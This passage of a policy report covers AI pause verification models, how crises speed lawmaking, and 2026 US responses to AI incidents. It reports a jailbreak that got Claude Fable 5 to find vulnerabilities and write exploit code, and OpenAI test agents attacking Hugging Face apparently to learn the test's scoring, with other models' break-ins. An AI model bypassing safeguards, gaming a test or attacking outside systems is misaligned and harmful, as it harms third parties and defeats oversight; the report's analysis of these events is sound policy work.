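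The UN Security Council can bind every member state much faster than a treaty can, because its resolutions don't need ratification. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. Governments then had to write the order into their own laws, and many took years to do it well. A resolution on AI could save several years of ratification, but it would need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

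### Why limits on AI need inspectors

If two rivals agree to stop training stronger models and one cheats, it could gain a lead that the other cannot close. Each government therefore needs to know that it would discover cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, as an example. The United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies would train models only in audited facilities, and research would be open to scrutiny.

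Nobody has built such a system, so estimates of how long it would take have to come from other fields. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet missiles of certain ranges, is an encouraging case because inspectors began work less than seven months after the two leaders signed it. But they were counting missiles at declared sites, and the negotiations had taken six years, including a long interruption. The treaty banning chemical weapons opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, and its members used the four years in between to prepare an inspectorate. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, with more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world, was still incomplete in 2025.

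AI inspectors would have to learn where the chips are and what they are computing, without seeing either country's secrets. That probably makes their job closer to chemical weapons inspections than to those under the INF Treaty. If Washington and Beijing opened talks in January 2027, signed as quickly as the mine ban's supporters did and had inspectors at work as quickly as under the INF Treaty in 1988, verification would begin around October 2028, just inside a deadline of late 2028. This very fast schedule is possible on paper, but the great powers avoided the mine ban, and the INF Treaty needed six years of diplomacy. Plan A's starting date of 2029 falls after the year in which the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher.

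### How growing computing power shortens an agreement's life

Counting chips once would not be enough, because countries keep adding computing power during a pause, and each addition makes a secret restart faster. In his companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan calculates that if computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late can repeat the same research with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half.

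*Agreements Have a Clock* works out what this does to a pause. Its example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which initially supply 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

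where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is about 3.9 and copying closes about 13% of the gap a month, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time a cheating follower needs to close it shrinks. In the full model, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day catches up in 12 months, while one that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months. An inspection system that takes 10 months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

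Gan then asks when both governments would still pay for enough monitoring. Let C be the value to a country of mutual restraint, R the value of an open race, T the value of cheating without a response, w the months available for detecting a cheat, and η the cost of monitoring. If m is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would produce while a country is cheating, an agreement needs

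m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

to deter cheating, and

m ≤ (C − R) / η

for both countries to consider the agreement worth its cost. Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27. Deterrence then requires 0.383/w findings a month, and neither country will pay for more than 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Would both countries still pay? |
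|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The date cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to resume its own programme after a finding, the date falls to month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. But if both sides also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts to month 25.5.

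These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of C, R and T for illustration and had no evidence from which to estimate how much governments value control. The cost of monitoring also leaves out what a country loses when inspectors see its secrets. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the leader in the same scenario resumes on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. If only reaching that level first mattered, a follower would gain much less by cheating. Cheating can also be deterred in this model even when it would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

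The prediction that the window will shrink is more reliable than the dates, as long as computing power keeps growing. In Gan's model, the window stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing, which suggests limiting the growth of computing power as well as the training of models. Such a limit would be expensive because the same chips serve paying customers.

Better algorithms could also weaken an agreement. It might ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³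 after five years to block the same capability. At sixtyfold, it would have to fall that far in about 16 months.

As the limit fell, inspectors would have to watch more facilities, including smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover a large amount of computing power from the start or expand over time, and warns that AI systems able to automate research could make algorithms improve faster. *The Closing Window* argues that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model. A pause that also stopped research on algorithms would delay that point, but it is harder for inspectors to detect a few people working on a better training method than to count chips.

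## Why crises speed up government, and when they do not

Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, partly because they already had guidelines to work from. Some national laws have passed even faster after a disaster, while other disasters have changed very little. Political scientists have three well-known explanations for the difference, and each implies something different about how soon a law can follow a crisis.

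### Streams, punctuations and focusing events

John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three "streams" that run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), people come to see a situation as something officials should deal with. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, and the strongest are detailed, workable and easy to implement. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood.

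A policy window opens when officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and they have a motive to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the solution usually has to be ready beforehand, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out the options from scratch, and most windows close unused. The time from crisis to law should therefore depend mainly on how much of the drafting is already done when the crisis hits.

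Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why the same institutions produce long periods of little change and then occasional large jumps, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A government can pay close attention to only a few issues at once, so specialists handle the rest out of public view. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) calls a group of specialists dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. Its members adjust policy in small steps and resist anything larger. When the issue reaches Congress and the president, newcomers join in and attract others, and they may overwhelm the specialists who were in charge.

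American crime policy changed this way in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings increased together, Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Such a jump doesn't require a single disaster, because pressure can build for years until a minor event triggers the change. On this theory, a government's past speed is a poor guide to its future speed, and one that has done almost nothing about a risk for ten years may do a great deal the next year.

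Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a plane crash to a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studied the disasters themselves, narrowed it to an event that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of future harm, concentrated on a place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He looked for an event's effects over the following two years, though they can fade much sooner (Birkland 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). Because both sides know that time is short, supporters of change rush to attach their proposal to the event, while opponents try to slow the debate until people start thinking about the costs.

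None of these theories can predict when a crisis will produce a law. Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards. But the theories do suggest looking at how much of the law existed before the disaster in past cases.

### From the event to the law

| Event | Law | Days from event to signature | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports of Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 11 October 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | 257 | A bill first introduced in June 1933 |
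| American press report on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 87 | A bill introduced in April 1961 |
| Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 | Many earlier requests for police and surveillance powers |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Bank rescue, 3 October 2008 | 18 | A Treasury contingency plan from April 2008 |
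| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 674 | Some ideas, but no complete bill |

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its manufacturer dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it without safety tests, which the law did not require. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal officials could seize the product mainly because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none.

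Congress had been arguing about a stronger drug law for more than four years. Manufacturers opposed it, and legislators disagreed about which agency should police advertising. After the deaths, Congress passed the law and added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. That requirement took effect the day President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law. No comparable disaster preceded the California and New York AI laws, and bargaining removed their strongest provisions.

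Twenty-two years later, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the safety requirement to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She kept asking the company applying to sell it for better evidence. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it in West Germany. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where some doctors had handed out trial samples.

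Most Americans learned of this from a *Washington Post* article about Kelsey in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's colleagues had just weakened his drug bill. The news revived it, and it became law within three months. Kefauver had mainly been concerned about high prices for drugs that often did not work. Congress dropped his pricing measures but required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety, although the law also tightened the rules for drug trials. The case matters for AI because the United States acted on a disaster that it had mostly avoided.

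The PATRIOT Act fits Kingdon's theory best. Many of its provisions were already on what Birkland calls the political right's wish list, and Bill Clinton's administration had also asked for broader wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks. Congress passed the law before anyone had thoroughly examined the causes of the attacks. The official commission did not begin work until the law had been in force for more than a year, and it reported in 2004.

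In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a confidential plan for buying bad mortgage assets from banks in case the financial system began to fail. Five days after Lehman collapsed that September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and the stock market fell by about 7% that day. Four days later, the House passed a revised bill. Legislators who disliked the rescue could see the harm from delay in daily share prices. Most policy problems, including AI risk, lack such a measure.

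After the same crisis, Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which was meant to prevent the next one. The act included a financial consumer agency, which the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. But Congress had to work out most of the law after the crash, when the panic had eased and banks had recovered enough to lobby against it. Dodd-Frank also left many details to regulators. Its limit on banks' trading for their own profit, known as the Volcker rule, did not fully apply until July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman failed.

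These five laws suggest that Congress can hand out money or widen an agency's powers within weeks but needs much longer to design rules for an industry. The two drug laws are only apparent exceptions, because Congress had started on each before the disaster. The 1938 law took five years from the first bill, and the 1962 law took 18 months. Because all five are laws that people remember, they cannot show how often a crisis produces legislation.

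### When a disaster changes little

Congress passed laws on COVID-19 very quickly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 passed between March and August 2020. The first, which provided $8.3 billion for the public health response, took two days from introduction to signature. Two others reused 2019 bills written for other purposes, so their official introduction dates are misleading. The remaining nine, including the first, took a median of 10 days, compared with 142 days for the first 25 laws of the 2023–2025 Congress.

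The 11 laws paid for tests and treatment, supported businesses and households, and relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None was designed to prevent another pandemic. Deegan, in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, notes that policy made after disasters often concentrates on response and relief rather than on preparing for the next event or reducing its damage. In a continuing emergency, this focus is partly unavoidable because people who are ill or out of work need help first.

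DeLeo and his co-authors expected Congress to reform the public health system once the pandemic receded, but it did so only in part. In December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but did not provide the $88 billion over five years that President Biden had requested for preparedness that year. Countries also did not agree on strict limits for the riskiest virus research. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book calling for a halt to frontier AI, describes such research as continuing "largely unfettered" in August 2025, though it acknowledges that the United States was moving to stop funding it. Scientists never settled whether the pandemic virus had escaped from a laboratory, which made it easier to reject the case for stricter rules.

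COVID-19 also differed from Birkland's model of a focusing event because it unfolded over months, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts. Many AI harms could arrive gradually too.

A government can also act fast and then lose in court. On 9 September 2021, Biden announced that large employers would have to make sure their workers were vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, published the rule 57 days later. OSHA normally takes almost eight years to issue a major standard, but the law lets it skip the usual steps if workers face a "grave danger". The rule covered about 84 million workers, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

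The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccination rule on 13 January 2022, before the testing requirement took effect. Six of the nine justices thought the challengers would probably win, because Congress had told OSHA to regulate workplace hazards and not public health in general. They noted that OSHA had used its emergency power only nine times before the pandemic, and that courts had fully upheld only one of the six rules that were challenged. On the same day, the Court allowed a narrower vaccination rule for health workers because it found clearer legal support for it. An emergency gives judges a reason to hear a case quickly, but they won't necessarily read an old statute more broadly. An agency that used a general safety law to halt an AI training run would face the same problem.

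Sometimes legislators cannot agree on what caused a disaster. After school shootings, people blame guns, video games, parents and underfunded schools. Birkland found that Congress mostly responded with tougher penalties and money for school security, among the few measures it had the power and the votes to pass. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* reports that support for stricter gun laws can rise by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but that public interest generally fades within a month. In 2022 Congress did pass a modest gun law 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, so a short window can be enough for a limited measure.

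People may also see the same accident as evidence of safety, because a near miss shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it from getting worse. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry told Congress that its backup systems had worked and prevented a disaster. An AI company could make the same argument, perhaps correctly, after catching an escaped agent.

### What speed costs

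A government that acts quickly may address the wrong problem. In 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the bank rescue becoming law, it decided to invest directly in banks instead. Congress had written the law broadly enough to allow this. That flexibility probably helped to stop the panic, but it also meant that legislators had approved a programme without knowing what it would do. In 2020 Congress set up emergency loans to help small businesses keep paying their staff. Economists led by David Autor later estimated that only 23–34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. To target the money better, the government would have needed information that it could not collect in a few weeks.

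Broad emergency powers also make overreach more likely. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let investigators ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government later used it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and the next month Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

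Congress set 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended Section 215 several times before that provision expired in March 2020. An expiry date forces a debate, but by then agencies rely on the power and can warn that losing it would be dangerous. An expiry date would still be useful in an AI emergency law, especially one that restricted publication or research, because legislators would have to vote again once they knew more.

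People with a plan ready may also use a crisis to pursue something largely unrelated to it. The supplement *Will there be warning shots?* cites the invasion of Iraq, which some members of the US government had wanted before September 11, as a precedent for how politicians could turn a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. The example is also a reason for caution, because a disaster could help prepared supporters pass a bad proposal too.

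Powers that outlast one emergency can also help in the next. The 1938 drug law, for example, enabled Kelsey to stop thalidomide, a drug nobody had in mind when Congress passed the law. The strongest objection is to emergency powers that are used in secret or have no clear limit, because the public has little chance to find out whether they work.

### What an AI warning shot would need

People who work on AI risk have long debated whether a smaller disaster would persuade governments to prevent a larger one. In August 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for such a "warning shot" to succeed and applied them to several possible events, including a cyberattack in which AI helps disrupt infrastructure such as power, water or fuel supplies.

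| Condition | What it requires | An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Plausible, since both infrastructure attacks and AI-run cyberattacks have occurred |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent the larger harm | Plausible, because current AI can already help attackers |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel its effects | Yes, if it interrupts daily life |
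| Sudden | The harm comes within a short period | Doubtful if attacks gradually become more common |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Doubtful, because experts have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed | People see AI as a cause | Fairly likely, because AI agents can leave recognisable traces |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely, because they may want more AI for defence |
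| Response available | A ready proposal has well-placed supporters | Depends on preparation, not on the attack |

Earlier attacks support these assessments. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember the attack. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and drivers queued for petrol. The Colonial attack was technically simpler but attracted far more attention because it disrupted more people's lives.

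AI's role may be easier to establish in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of changes to their code indicated that AI agents were doing much of the work. In 2025 Anthropic found that attackers had used its coding tool to carry out most of a spying operation. It then argued that it should keep developing such models because defenders need the same abilities. That may well be true, and it shows why backlash is the hardest condition to meet. After the November 2026 attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, the prime minister called for a global compact on AI but not for a halt to its development. If a hostile country were behind the attack, the public would probably also be angry at that country rather than at AI developers.

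The paper that proposed the eight conditions concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should therefore act now. This conclusion depends partly on the paper's standard for success, which is a response that prevents superintelligence. By that standard, an attack that led only to better cyber defences would be a failure. The conditions are still useful to people who want less than a halt, but lesser measures need fewer of them. For example, a rule on reporting incidents does not require the public to turn against AI.

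The response to the Colonial Pipeline cyberattack shows how much can happen without such a backlash. Five days after the attack, Biden signed an order on cybersecurity for federal agencies and their software suppliers, which his staff had been preparing since an earlier hack. Twenty days after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered major pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. It could skip the usual rulemaking because Congress had given it emergency powers in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Congress passed a wider reporting law for infrastructure in March 2022, about ten months after the pipeline attack. The law left the details to another agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

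*Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI able to overpower humanity would probably not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster is likely to involve a weaker system. Developers could then blame criminals, or say that a smarter model would have refused to help. The supplement also said in 2025 that people had mostly shrugged off the warning signs so far. That is harder to maintain after 2026, when AI agents attacked real companies and officials demanded explanations. But the first argument does not depend on public indifference, because people can be very worried about hackers and still see no reason to limit the training of stronger models.

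### The hope that governments could act within weeks

Other people concerned about AI are more optimistic. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a concrete incident may open discussion of measures that now look politically impossible, such as pauses, limits on release and mandatory oversight. The bank rescue is a good precedent, because a Republican administration that generally favoured free markets asked to spend $700 billion on banks' bad assets, and Congress agreed within 18 days of Lehman's collapse.

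Some people doubt that governments need a disaster before they act quickly. The harms that politicians were slow to regulate usually did not threaten their own lives, but an uncontrolled AI might kill them too. Leaders who understood this might treat it like the threat of war. Supporters of this view note that governments recognised the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But that recognition did not lead to quick control. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed international control of atomic energy in 1946 and failed to agree, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1970.

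A government is most likely to act quickly when the measure is simple and it already has the power to impose it. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, American aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land. Roughly 4,500 planes did so within a few hours. Officials knew where the planes were, pilots were used to following their instructions, and the order required no new law. Stopping a handful of large AI training runs could in principle be just as simple, but officials would need to know where the runs were and have clear authority over the companies.

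A halt would also have a short effect time, because a model that nobody has trained cannot escape. A rule requiring developers to make their models safe would take longer to reduce the risk, even if Congress passed it in a week. In Gan's scenario, described earlier, bringing the risk down to the permitted level takes at least 17 months. If a frightening event in January 2028 led to such a rule by March, the risk would reach that level in August 2029 at the earliest.

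## How the United States responded to AI warnings in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new AI model, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter that led it to withdraw the model worldwide. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. The July case was arguably the more serious warning, because the agents had attacked an outside company, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December. Officials could stretch an existing power to fit the June case, but any new duty for AI developers after the July attack had to go through Congress.

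### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already tested Fable's safeguards with the government. Officials had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

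Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Government officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the company says that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

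At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

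Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not cover training, so Anthropic could continue developing stronger models as long as it kept these two away from foreigners.

### The legal power behind it

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend them to a new case by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Lawfare points out that the letter takes effect immediately, without advance public notice or a comment period.

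Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

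Neither ground seems to cover what Anthropic was doing. Fable 5's users send requests over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model itself. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software on someone else's computers is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS could not already do so.

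Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument the government might make in reply, that access could amount to handing over the technology because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. But export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Lawfare was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal framework "facially plausible".

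On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably gave the court less reason to rule on the underlying question.

### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On 26 June, two weeks into the shutdown, Lutnick let the company offer Mythos 5 to a selected group again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the public had been without it for 19 days.

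During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

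None of the changes that Anthropic described would stop a foreign national from using Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear how the company had addressed the concern about foreign access. The changes mostly affected what the model would do for any user, although the legal justification for the restrictions was about who could use it. The government apparently wanted a safety fix and used export law because it had no more suitable power.

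### Whether the evidence justified the order

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had been used to find a few minor, already known flaws. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

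Anthropic later tested how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do, the marginal risk that Bommasani and his co-authors wanted policymakers to study. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those tests were sound, taking Fable 5 offline did very little to limit attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting the company within two days of the order.

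An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously, which the company denies. Fox also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That would be a much better reason for a shutdown than a few known bugs. But the government gave Anthropic no written evidence of the workaround with the order, and the detailed public account of the tests comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards warranted an emergency order.

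The order was at least easy to undo. Users lost access for less than three weeks, whereas a tool that helped criminals break into hospitals could have done lasting damage. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to protect critical infrastructure, so the pause may have made some systems less safe.

The process was weak even if the decision was right. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter, and that the law did not require a review. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.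 The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

Secrecy was a particular problem here because the government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the June order, but outsiders could not rule it out. Published criteria and a right of appeal would have made it easier to do so. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

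### Why the government could act so fast

The recognition, decision and implementation lags for Fable 5 together took no more than three days, and the order took almost no time to have an effect. The response was this fast partly because Congress had already passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, without a model like this in mind. Anthropic also ran the model on servers it controlled or rented, so it could comply within hours. If it had published the model for anyone to download, the government could not have used a letter to recall the copies.

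The order also affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the June executive order. The executive order was formally voluntary, but a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its main product for 19 days would have had good reason to cooperate.

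This arrangement can get results quickly, but it is unpredictable. A company cannot know which test result will prompt a letter, and a future administration could stop sending letters.

### After the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

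This warning had several of the features that helped earlier disasters lead to laws. The attack was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and the company responsible accepted that AI agents had carried it out. Legislators also had a draft bill ready. The table counts days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Government and politics | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
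| 16 July | 0 | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | 4 | | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 23 July | 7 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | |
| 30 July | 14 | | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its own models |
| 7 August | 22 | | OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that does not meet stricter controls |
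| 18 August | 33 | | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 28 August | 43 | | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run of this kind, which it had kept on hold |
| 31 August | 46 | California's legislature reaches its last day for passing ordinary bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anthropic says it has paused riskier training and outside cyber tests for several weeks |
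| 14 September | 60 | President Trump has by now rejected new guardrails | |
| 16 September | 62 | 107 House Democrats ask for a vote on AI safeguards | |
| 25 September | 71 | | OpenAI has by now paused most work in which its strongest models use tools, after another incident |
| 29 September | 75 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | |
| 3 November | 110 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | |
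| 16 November | 123 | Commerce releases a rule on overseas computing | |
| 2 December | 139 | Congress has still passed no comprehensive AI law | |

Congress was slower than the bills of 23 July suggest, because one of them came from an earlier draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, six weeks before the attack became public. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they turned part of that draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Both bills would also let an official order a halt in an emergency.

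California's bills were introduced even earlier, in February 2025, as part of the state's ordinary two-year session. SB 813 covers independent organisations that would check AI models against safety standards, and AB 1405 covers a state register of AI auditors. They can't be used to measure how quickly the state reacted to an attack that happened 17 months later.

Pressure for a federal response grew in September. On the 16th, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a planned recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Trump had already dismissed the idea, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the 29th, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

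These promises overlap with what the FRONTIER Act would require, and the companies made them 75 days after the disclosure, far sooner than Congress could have imposed them. The accord has no legal force, though. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not the penalties a statute could impose.

AI then became a major issue in the November elections. In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it does not show how many voters were concerned about rogue agents and how many about electricity bills. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

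### The companies' own pauses

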